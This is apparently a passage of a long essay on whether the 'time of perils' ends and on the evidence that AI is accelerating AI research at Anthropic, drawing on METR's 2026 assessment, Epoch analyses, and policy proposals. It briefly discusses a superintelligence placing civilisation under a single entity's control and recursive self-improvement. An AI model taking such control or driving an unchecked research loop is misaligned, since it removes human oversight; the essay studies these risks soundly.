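Ord uses *existential security* to mean a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He hopes humanity will reach it by growing up. He treats humanity as a single young agent that could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people changed little.

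Thorstad thinks this lacks detail and examines two of the virtues, unity and patience. Unity would help, because all countries acting as one would have twenty times the interest in preventing extinction that a country with 5% of the world's people has. But cutting the risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. Citizens' assemblies or official commissioners who represent future generations could make governments more patient. Such bodies have had some effect on climate policy, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they were.

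The argument about unity is weaker than it looks because it measures how much more countries would want safety, which may differ from how much safer they would become. If each country wants a dangerous weapon only because its rivals have it, a binding agreement could remove most of the danger even if nobody cared more about extinction. The agreement would still have to hold for thousands of years and cover weapons that nobody has invented yet. Wiser institutions could plausibly make the world several times safer, but there is little evidence that they could make it thousands of times safer within a century or two.

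### Settling space

Sagan also thought that every surviving civilisation would have to settle other worlds, so that one disaster could not kill everyone. Thorstad replies that this mainly protects against asteroids and volcanoes, which make up a tiny part of the risk on Ord's estimates. He doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take over the Earth, and thinks that people who had designed a pandemic to kill everyone could probably send it there too. A civilisation spread over many light years would be safer, because nothing could reach all its parts quickly, but settling that far would take millennia.

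The number of worlds matters less than how separate they are. If six worlds each had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing them all would be about 0.006%. But if one in a hundred of Earth's extinction-level disasters also destroyed every other world, that chance would be at least 0.2%, however many worlds there were. That is twenty times the 0.01% in the example above.

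In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) begins from the suspicion that existential risks are multiplying and that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer". That may be true, but it doesn't show that a game-changer will be available in time.

### Growth that pays for safety

Thorstad calls economic growth probably the best argument for the time of perils. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may have become advanced enough to destroy itself before becoming rich enough to spend much on safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner built on this idea to argue that faster growth can make long-run survival more likely.

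Part of their argument is that faster technological progress shortens the time people spend in danger. Suppose that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the current level of technology, and that people must pass through a dangerous range of technology to reach a safe one. If the risk in that range is 0.2% a year, crossing it in fifty years instead of a century lowers the chance of catastrophe on the way from 18% to about 10%. Stopping inside the range would be the worst choice, because any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually makes catastrophe almost certain. If no safe range lies ahead, catastrophe is certain at any speed. So if risk depends only on the level of technology, acceleration never lowers the chance of surviving for good.

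The other part gives a reason to expect a safe range. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the yearly risk as

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology and also the most that people could consume, $x$ is the share of this that they do consume, and $\bar{\delta}$ is a constant. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. Better technology always raises the risk if $x$ stays the same. But consumption is $C = Ax$, so the equation can also take the form

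$$\delta = \bar{\delta}A^{\alpha-\beta}C^{\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, people whose technology improves can keep their old standard of living, spend all the gains on safety and end up safer.

Whether they would choose to spend enough depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its appeal as they get richer. In the model, a parameter $\gamma$ measures this, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1. Poor people accept danger to escape poverty, but once they are rich, they gain little from another purchase and have a better life to lose. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists expect for pollution. This pattern can occur even if nobody cares much about the distant future.

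In an example with $\gamma = 1.5$ and 2% growth, the risk is now about 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The parameters are only illustrative.

The decline is also slow. The paper's formulas imply that the yearly risk in this example eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, so it takes some 170 years to halve and about 18 centuries to reach 0.01% per century. Because the risk keeps shrinking, all future risk together amounts to a 35% chance of catastrophe. Eighteen centuries seems far too long by the table above because the table holds the risk at 20% until the danger ends. The case for stewardship can still hold despite a long dangerous period if the total risk in that period is modest.

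### Objections to the growth argument

Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's original model for making consumption the source of the danger. Burning more fuel worsens climate change, but the risks from engineered viruses and AI come from new knowledge. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model, which does make risk depend directly on technology, withstands this criticism.

Thorstad's objection that safety research can itself be dangerous is harder to answer. Ord and others worry that technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. The model excludes the worst version of this problem by assuming that $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$. Without that assumption, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. No one has measured either number for engineered viruses or AI, so the model shows what a safe future would require but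 doesn't show that one is likely.

The other main assumption is that a planner chooses the best balance between consumption and safety. Real countries would rather leave safety spending to others, and elections reward quick results. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman added that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, which can happen however rich they are. This is probably the most serious objection, because wealth reduces the temptation to take risks for more consumption but may not reduce the fear of rivals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

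Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe how the adjustment could fail with AI. If people fix the values of a very powerful AI system before they realise that growth is raising existential risk, the system may underestimate the risk, and the spending on safety may never happen.

The result also changes if the danger comes from *developing* technologies rather than having them, as with Bostrom's urn. Suppose that the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power $\zeta$. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by $2^{\zeta}$ and halves the time taken, so the total risk changes by a factor of

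$$2^{\zeta-1}$$

If $\zeta$ is 1, speed makes no difference to total risk, because people face the same risks sooner. If $\zeta$ is 2, perhaps because regulators can't keep up, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Stopping is then the safest choice, the opposite of the earlier result. Better policy can make acceleration safe over a wider range of values of $\zeta$, but whether acceleration raises or lowers risk depends on facts about each technology.

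In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but a weak argument against slowing a particular dangerous technology. They say that promoting vaccines while discouraging ways to engineer pathogens may do more good than changing the speed of all technological development. A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly argued that people could lower the peak in risk without slowing growth, by spending a larger share on safety.

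### A superintelligence that secures the future

The last route is the only one that requires an intelligence explosion, or at least machines far more capable than people. Bostrom has suggested that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk. *High risk, low reward* sets this aside in a note because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. Thorstad has argued elsewhere against the singularity hypothesis, and anyone who accepts those arguments should expect little from this route.

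Superintelligence fits the conditions in the table better than the others do. Superintelligent machines might arrive within decades, and a machine with lasting control could in principle prevent wars and dangerous research everywhere. If such machines arrived this century and either destroyed humanity or made it safe, the dangerous period would last only one century. If the risk after that were 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% would be worth $200v$.

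That last condition is hard to defend. Inescapable control by a single entity would be an existential catastrophe unless its goals were and remained good. And anyone who agrees with Vinge that people can't foresee what superhuman minds will do has little basis for putting the later risk at 0.01% rather than 1%. At 1%, the gain falls from $200v$ to $2v$. AI is also the largest danger on Ord's estimates. Someone could accept all this and still think it vital to prevent an AI catastrophe, but the prospect of lower risk later would be a poor reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

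### How likely the end has to be

None of the four routes is dependable. But the time of perils doesn't have to be likely to matter. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the danger ending after this century, with a later risk of 0.01%, and otherwise expects 20% per century forever. For them, the expected value of a 10% cut in this century's risk is

$$0.99 \times 0.1v + 0.01 \times 200v \approx 2.1v$$

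This value is about 21 times what it would be if they ruled out the time of perils. They would have to put the chance of a time of perils below about one in 2,000 for it to contribute less than the ordinary gain. So to conclude that the value is modest, they would have to be very confident that the time of perils is false, not just doubt it.

Thorstad could answer that a 2,000-fold fall in risk within a century is an extreme hypothesis that should get a tiny probability. A 1% chance of a smaller fall, to a risk of 1%, would add only $0.02v$. Nobody has data that would settle these numbers, so people who agree about the present danger can reasonably differ a hundredfold about the value of reducing it.

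### The case from people alive now

Governments can justify much prevention without settling any of this. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the standard cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate about a 1.85% chance of one over a decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

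They then project that a set of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of people, this would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

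Shulman and Thornley's weakest number is the programme's 0.1 percentage point cut in risk, which they defend as plausible but do not derive. The programme would break even with a cut of about 0.06 points, or about 3% of the risk they start from. If the risk were ten times lower, the programme would have to remove a third of it to break even, which is much less believable. Even with a more typical value per life and a discount rate of 3%, it would have to remove about 13% of that lower risk. The argument is strong on Ord's risk estimates but less certain on much lower ones, though cheaper parts of the programme might still pass a cost-benefit test.

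Here, unlike in Thorstad's first model, a higher risk makes a proportional cut more valuable, because the lives at stake are those of people living now, and danger in later centuries doesn't reduce their number. *High risk, low reward* accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for people alive today.

Cost-benefit analysis gives weaker support to measures that mainly help later generations. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. These would save few of the people now alive, but governments could still pay for them to the extent that citizens want to help future people. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would provide about $1.65 billion annually.

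Shulman and Thornley also argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. The best measures pass the ordinary test, and each makes the next less useful. For example, if safer research halves a 1% risk from engineered pathogens, monitoring that would have removed half a percentage point on its own now removes only a quarter of a point. But a small difference in risk can still matter a lot in value. If the danger ends after this century and the later risk is 0.01%, reducing risk by another 0.1 percentage points is worth $10v$. If the risk stays at 20% forever, the same reduction is worth $0.005v$.

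### Which duties depend on the danger ending

Vaccines, monitoring and arms control can be worth paying for whether or not the danger ends, because they protect people now alive. There is also still reason to care for the next few generations, since they will probably exist even if the risk is 20% per century. Jonas's duty not to destroy the conditions for human life doesn't depend on how long humanity will last either, though it gives little guidance on how much to spend.

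The claim that reducing extinction risk matters astronomically more than anything else, which people might use to justify large sacrifices, loses most of its force unless the danger ends. But it doesn't always depend on a singularity. If the risk is 20% per century and falls to 0.01% only after fifty centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth $0.1v$. If the risk is 1% per century over the same period, the cut is worth about $6v$, because humanity has a good chance of surviving until the danger ends. Slow improvements in institutions and wealth could therefore be enough to support the claim if the present risk is fairly low. If the risk is as high as Ord thinks, the claim requires a much faster way out, and superintelligence is the only one of the four that seems likely to be fast enough.

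## Whether AI progress in 2025 and 2026 shows a trend or a feedback loop

If superintelligence is both the quickest way out of the dangerous period and the largest danger within it, it matters a great deal whether the research loop that could produce it has begun. AI systems improved very quickly in 2025 and 2026, but that alone doesn't show that the loop has begun, because progress can be fast without one.

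Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some index, 5 from more computing power and 5 from better software. Later they gain 20 points a year. This could happen in two ways that would look the same on a chart of the scores. The company may have doubled both contributions by buying chips and hiring researchers, in which case spending explains the acceleration. Or computing power may still bring 5 points, in which case software must now bring 15, three times as many as before. Unless the company has hired on a huge scale, AI is then probably doing part of the research.

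So the sign of a feedback loop is an acceleration explained by AI's own contribution to research, not by additional computing power and staff. Even this would show only that AI speeds up AI research. The loop can sustain itself only if each improvement also adds enough to the research to bring the next one sooner.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for an acceleration on four measures of AI ability. These were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and two indexes built for the study, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a programming test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The study fitted eight curves to each measure, where $y$ is the score and $t$ is the number of years since the first model in the data.

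| Curve | Formula | How progress changes |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Two straight lines | Separate $a$ and $b$ for reasoning models and for others | Constant within each group |
| Line with at most one break | The data choose whether and where it breaks | Constant before and after the break |
| Line with a logarithmic term | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Speeds up slowly |
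| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Yearly gain rises by a constant amount |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Speeds up more when $p$ is larger |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Yearly gain doubles at fixed intervals |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Goes to infinity at $t_0$ |

A curve with more adjustable constants can nearly always fit past data more closely, so the researchers judged the curves on data they had held back. They fitted each curve to the earliest models, used it to predict the scores of models from the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. They also tried prediction periods ranging from a single release to a year, and four ways of selecting the data. One kept only models that beat all their predecessors, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions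 were the same each time.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures, compared with a single line through the data from 2023 onwards. The pair of straight lines predicted best across these three. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, started with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single line predicted best. Epoch suggests that companies may not have focused their training on tests of this kind, but its data also include only about a year of models from before the change, which makes a break hard to detect.

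Two straight lines suggest a change of method more than a feedback loop. In 2024, companies began letting models use more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. If better models had then been speeding up the research, the line for reasoning models should have curved upwards.

The test is not strong evidence against a loop either. On each of the three measures, several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The data end in spring 2026, too early to show much of a loop that began that year. The three measures also consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answer. Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

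### A measure that ran out of tasks

METR's time horizons also show an acceleration, but its size depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time changed as follows.

| Models included | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
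| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row uses their old values in both columns. The doubling time is shorter for more recent periods, as it should be if progress is speeding up. But the new tasks also made progress since 2023 look about a quarter faster, even though the models had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

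The values for the newest models are especially uncertain because few tasks were long enough to challenge them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a skilled person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. That range covers about two doublings, or six months of progress at the recent pace. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to about a month of progress.

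By May 2026, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more and said that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Time horizons provide good evidence that progress has been faster since 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but because of this limit they provide hardly any evidence about whether it sped up again in 2026.

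### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

To tell a feedback loop from a trend, researchers need to know what went into the progress as well as the results, and AI companies keep most information about those inputs secret. METR obtained unusual access to this information at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

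The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed some 15 Anthropic employees. An extract in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) lists the data that Anthropic shared, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, so it relied partly on Anthropic's measurements.

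METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement is that the company is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that members of METR's team disagreed.

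Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models finished training between July and October. Thezvi points out that, from the public models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to maintain, but the best evidence for a lasting change of pace therefore comes from models that outsiders cannot test.

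### Why the figure could be 1.4

The result also varies with the method. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate when it changed its analysis choices, and 1.1 would be almost no acceleration. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. The first is that Anthropic's early scores may understate how fast its models were improving before October 2025, which would make the later rate look better by comparison. If that explains the whole gap, the true earlier rate was about 36% higher than the AECI scores imply, since 1.9 divided by 1.4 is 1.36. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case competitors' scores are presumably a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Which explanation is right matters because a year at 1.4 times the old rate brings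 less than five additional months of progress, compared with almost eleven at 1.9.

Errors in the other direction are also plausible. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the models already get most answers right, and METR saw signs that AECI sometimes rose more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Some growth rates had also increased again shortly before the assessment ended.

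Even a perfect index of this kind would leave out much of what researchers do. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or another language model can grade. Deciding which experiment is worth running is not such a task, and a research feedback loop may slow down at that step.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the most important finding on whether there is a feedback loop, because it rules out the simplest alternative explanation. Other explanations remain, such as changes in staff or in the compute available for experiments, and METR accepts that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

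Its guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, which means 80% of the added speed, not of all progress. If the old rate is 1 and the present rate is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be improving at a rate of 1.2, so AI makes progress about two-thirds faster than it would otherwise be. If the present rate is only 1.4, the same share implies that AI makes progress about 30% faster.

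METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If METR is right, AI became the main cause of the acceleration only after it had started. Benchmark scores cannot show such a change of cause. The evidence for it comes from interviews and internal data, much of which the public cannot see.

People still direct the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that research speeds up mainly because AI assists them, not because it makes discoveries by itself. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". The feedback loop METR found therefore depends on human researchers, who use each new model to help build the next.

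METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would stop further progress within twelve months. This counts somewhat against the objection that a shortage of experiments would quickly stall the loop. But METR is not confident in its assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. A bottleneck could also reduce the gains from AI without stopping progress.

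### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included details of the bottlenecks, intermediate measurements and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR told readers what kinds of evidence were missing and acknowledged that they have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

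Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but someone would need to know the causes to tell whether the speed-up came from a feedback loop or a series of good ideas.

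Anthropic's reports of how much AI has sped up its research show how much wording can matter. In its public risk report of August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the speedup might plausibly exceed that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

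### Self-reports, code and revenue

Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them far more than the benchmark scores suggest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, on average. That was double the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

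These answers come from informal polls on the company's Slack, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. They are also hard to reconcile with the measured progress. If computing power supplied half of Anthropic's old rate of 1 and still supplies that 0.5, software supplies the other 1.5 of the current rate of 2. METR guesses that software would supply 0.7 without AI. On these figures, AI has roughly doubled the pace of software progress, far short of multiplying it by 12.

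Part of the difference could be real, because an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for training runs and agree with colleagues on what to try. But people are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025, while the programmers thought the tools made them faster. In May 2026, METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a previous risk report, citing the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys.

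The experiment with programmers has since become harder to repeat. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger one that started in August 2025 with newer tools. More and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. The programmers who benefit most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the data probably understate its benefit. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and they could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. So the slowdown in the earlier experiment is no guide to 2026, and the newer experiment doesn't provide a reliable figure to replace it.

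Code output is easier to measure than productivity, but its value is uncertain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, modelled what the rise in Anthropic's code output implies for the speed of its research. If coding takes half of researchers' time and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, even instantaneous coding would only double their code output. A much larger rise would mean either that the other work limits output less strictly, or that researchers now write code that previously wasn't worth the effort. In the second case, they might test many more ideas without finding good ones much more often. Kwa presents his conclusion as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

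Revenue growth also seems to be accelerating, but a shift in revenue share between companies can produce this effect even if each company grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the total revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. He points out that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. For example, if one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and the other grows 10-fold, total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

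### Why a doubled rate doesn't settle the returns to research

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the feedback loop may not sustain itself. With a fixed stock of chips, that depends on whether the returns to research, $r$, exceed 1. You would see a doubled pace shortly after AI began to help with research, whether or not $r$ exceeds 1.

Suppose that software efficiency used to double every 12 months, and that AI takes over the research and brings the next doubling in 6. If each later doubling takes $q$ times as long as the one before, the time $T$ in months needed for $n$ doublings is

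$$T = 6\,\frac{q^n-1}{q-1}$$

With the values from the earlier derivation, $q$ is 0.71 when $r$ is 2 and 1.41 when $r$ is two-thirds. When $r$ is 1, every doubling takes 6 months.

| Returns to research | Doublings in the first year | Doublings in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| $r = 2$ | 2.5 | The formula reaches infinity after about 20 months |
| $r = 1$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $r = 2/3$ | 1.7 | 1.1 |

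The old pace was one doubling a year, so progress in the first year is between 1.7 and 2.5 times as fast as before. If an index rises by the same number of points for each doubling, all three results fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the second year, progress either explodes, continues at the doubled rate or falls almost back to its old pace. We cannot tell which of these will happen from a single year of data as noisy as Anthropic's.

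Real research differs from this example because people still do much of it and the stock of chips keeps growing. Growing computing power produces better models, which help more with research, so the pace could keep rising for some time even if $r$ were below 1. To show that the software loop sustains itself, researchers would need evidence that AI's contribution still rose fast enough with computing power held constant.

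The best available estimate suggests that the loop was not yet strong enough to run away. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research effort rises by no more than 9% per ECI point, short of the roughly 15% needed. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold rise, while the threshold requires about a fourfold rise. The 9% relies on engineers' reports that probably exaggerate AI's help, so the true shortfall may be larger, but the estimate also predates METR's findings. An acceleration at Anthropic is compatible with this estimate, because a loop can speed up research without running away.

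Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made a more direct objection in his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He read OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. If newer models score better on benchmarks but no better on a company's own research, then gains in ability do little to improve research, and a feedback loop depends on that improvement. Naam's evidence covers only one set of tasks at OpenAI, so it doesn't contradict METR's assessment of Anthropic, but it makes it riskier to assume that the same acceleration is happening everywhere.

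The evidence makes it fairly likely that progress at Anthropic has accelerated and that AI is now an important cause. This conclusion rests on more than extending a trend, because METR examined the inputs and ruled out faster growth in training compute. But most of the evidence for AI's role is secret, and none of the public evidence shows that the feedback loop could keep accelerating without more chips and people.

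### How forecasters responded in November

Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Even the low end of METR's interval for AECI was a surprise to anyone who held those views.

Thezvi also calculates that the doubled pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. A simple extrapolation in the same article puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The article uses the term to mean that AI does the research without people, which is much more than the assistance METR observed. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data on its own research and expects Claude to lead that research by mid-2027 and plausibly to automate nearly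 all of it by the end of that year.

The revisions are reasonable given the unexpected evidence, but the new dates come from extending past trends, a method that a feedback loop is supposed to make obsolete. Todd's forecast extends a curve of the share of research that Claude leads. Anthropic, using its own models as raters, put that share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. If the remaining tasks are harder than those AI took over first, the curve will flatten before it reaches full automation. If AI instead becomes much better at choosing what to study, the curve could get there sooner.

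McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up Anthropic's research. On 5 November he promised that the company would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress "in the coming weeks". Separate figures for staff, experiments and AI labour would be more useful than another overall rate of progress, because outsiders could use them to estimate how much more research each improvement in AI leads to.

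## What each view implies for planning

Forecasts that shift after a single report are a poor basis for a timetable, but governments and companies still have to decide what to do first. Their choices depend on how much time they have, whether they could correct a mistake, and how far they can trust the forecasts.

| View | Time available | Chance to correct mistakes | Confidence in the forecast |
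|---|---|---|---|
| The growth curve continues | Decades, with a wide margin | Good unless growth jumps | Low for any particular date |
| Research feeds back on itself | Perhaps only months once the loop takes hold | Poor once the loop takes hold | Moderate at best |
| Prediction fails | Until machines surpass people | Unknown afterwards | Very low beyond that point |
| No singularity is in prospect | Decades | Good, as with past technologies | Fairly high for the near future |
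| Growing power is reason enough | None to spare, since the danger already exists | None after extinction | Little needed |

Someone who expects the growth curve to continue would test long commitments, such as pensions and power grids, against several growth rates, because the dates fitted to the curve are so unstable. Someone who expects a research loop would try to finish slow work, such as laws and treaties, before the loop speeds up. Vinge thought long-term planning impractical if a singularity was coming, but his view still gives people a reason to avoid decisions they can't undo. A planner who expects no singularity can wait for problems to appear and then regulate them, as governments did with cars. Someone worried about the power people already have has no date to wait for, and would first try to prevent the few mistakes that nobody could recover from.

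### A rule that takes two years

A government that took 24 months to make a rule about AI, from first draft to enforcement, would be moving quickly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

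The table shows how far AI capability would rise in the meantime on three curves. The first two have doubling times close to METR's figures for time horizons since 2019 and since 2023. The third is an invented feedback loop in which each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling in 4 months, then shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
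| Rise after 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 3-fold |
| Rise after 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold | The formula has run out |
| Months until a 16-fold rise | 28 | 16 | 12 |

On the third curve, all the doublings together take

$$\frac{4}{1-0.8} = 20 \text{ months}$$

so the formula reaches infinity four months before the rule exists. Real progress would hit some limit first, but the officials drafting the rule could not use the curve to work out what they would be regulating. They would also find it hard to tell early on which curve they were following. Two doublings take 8 months on the second curve and 7.2 on the third, a difference well within the error of any existing measure of AI ability.

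An 11-fold rise in time horizons over two years doesn't mean that AI is 11 times as dangerous or as widely used. On the diffusion view, firms and hospitals would have changed much less than the models in that time, so a rule about how people use AI might still fit by the time it took effect, while a rule about how companies build AI would more likely be out of date.

The three curves differ much less after six months than after 24. A government that can't tell which curve is right may therefore gain more from acting faster than from forecasting better. For example, a legislature could pass a law that lets an agency impose predefined restrictions once a specified trigger occurs. But a rule written that early may not fit the danger that arises.

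### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. It calls for protecting the free press and fair labour markets, hiring more technical experts in government, funding research on risks, and protecting whistleblowers. It would also require companies to report accidents and misuse, and encourage software developers and other defenders to adopt AI early so that they find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

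The essay opposes restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, a policy it calls nonproliferation. Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, which makes the restriction harder to enforce. A society that relied on a handful of models would also suffer badly if one of them failed. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer open models, which anyone can download and run, and several regulators instead of one.

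These proposals assume that harm arrives gradually enough for people to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and say that open releases, wide access to AI for defence and competing regulators help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Most of their other proposals don't have this drawback, since people who fear an intelligence explosion need incident reports and expert officials just as much.

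### What people would have to settle beforehand

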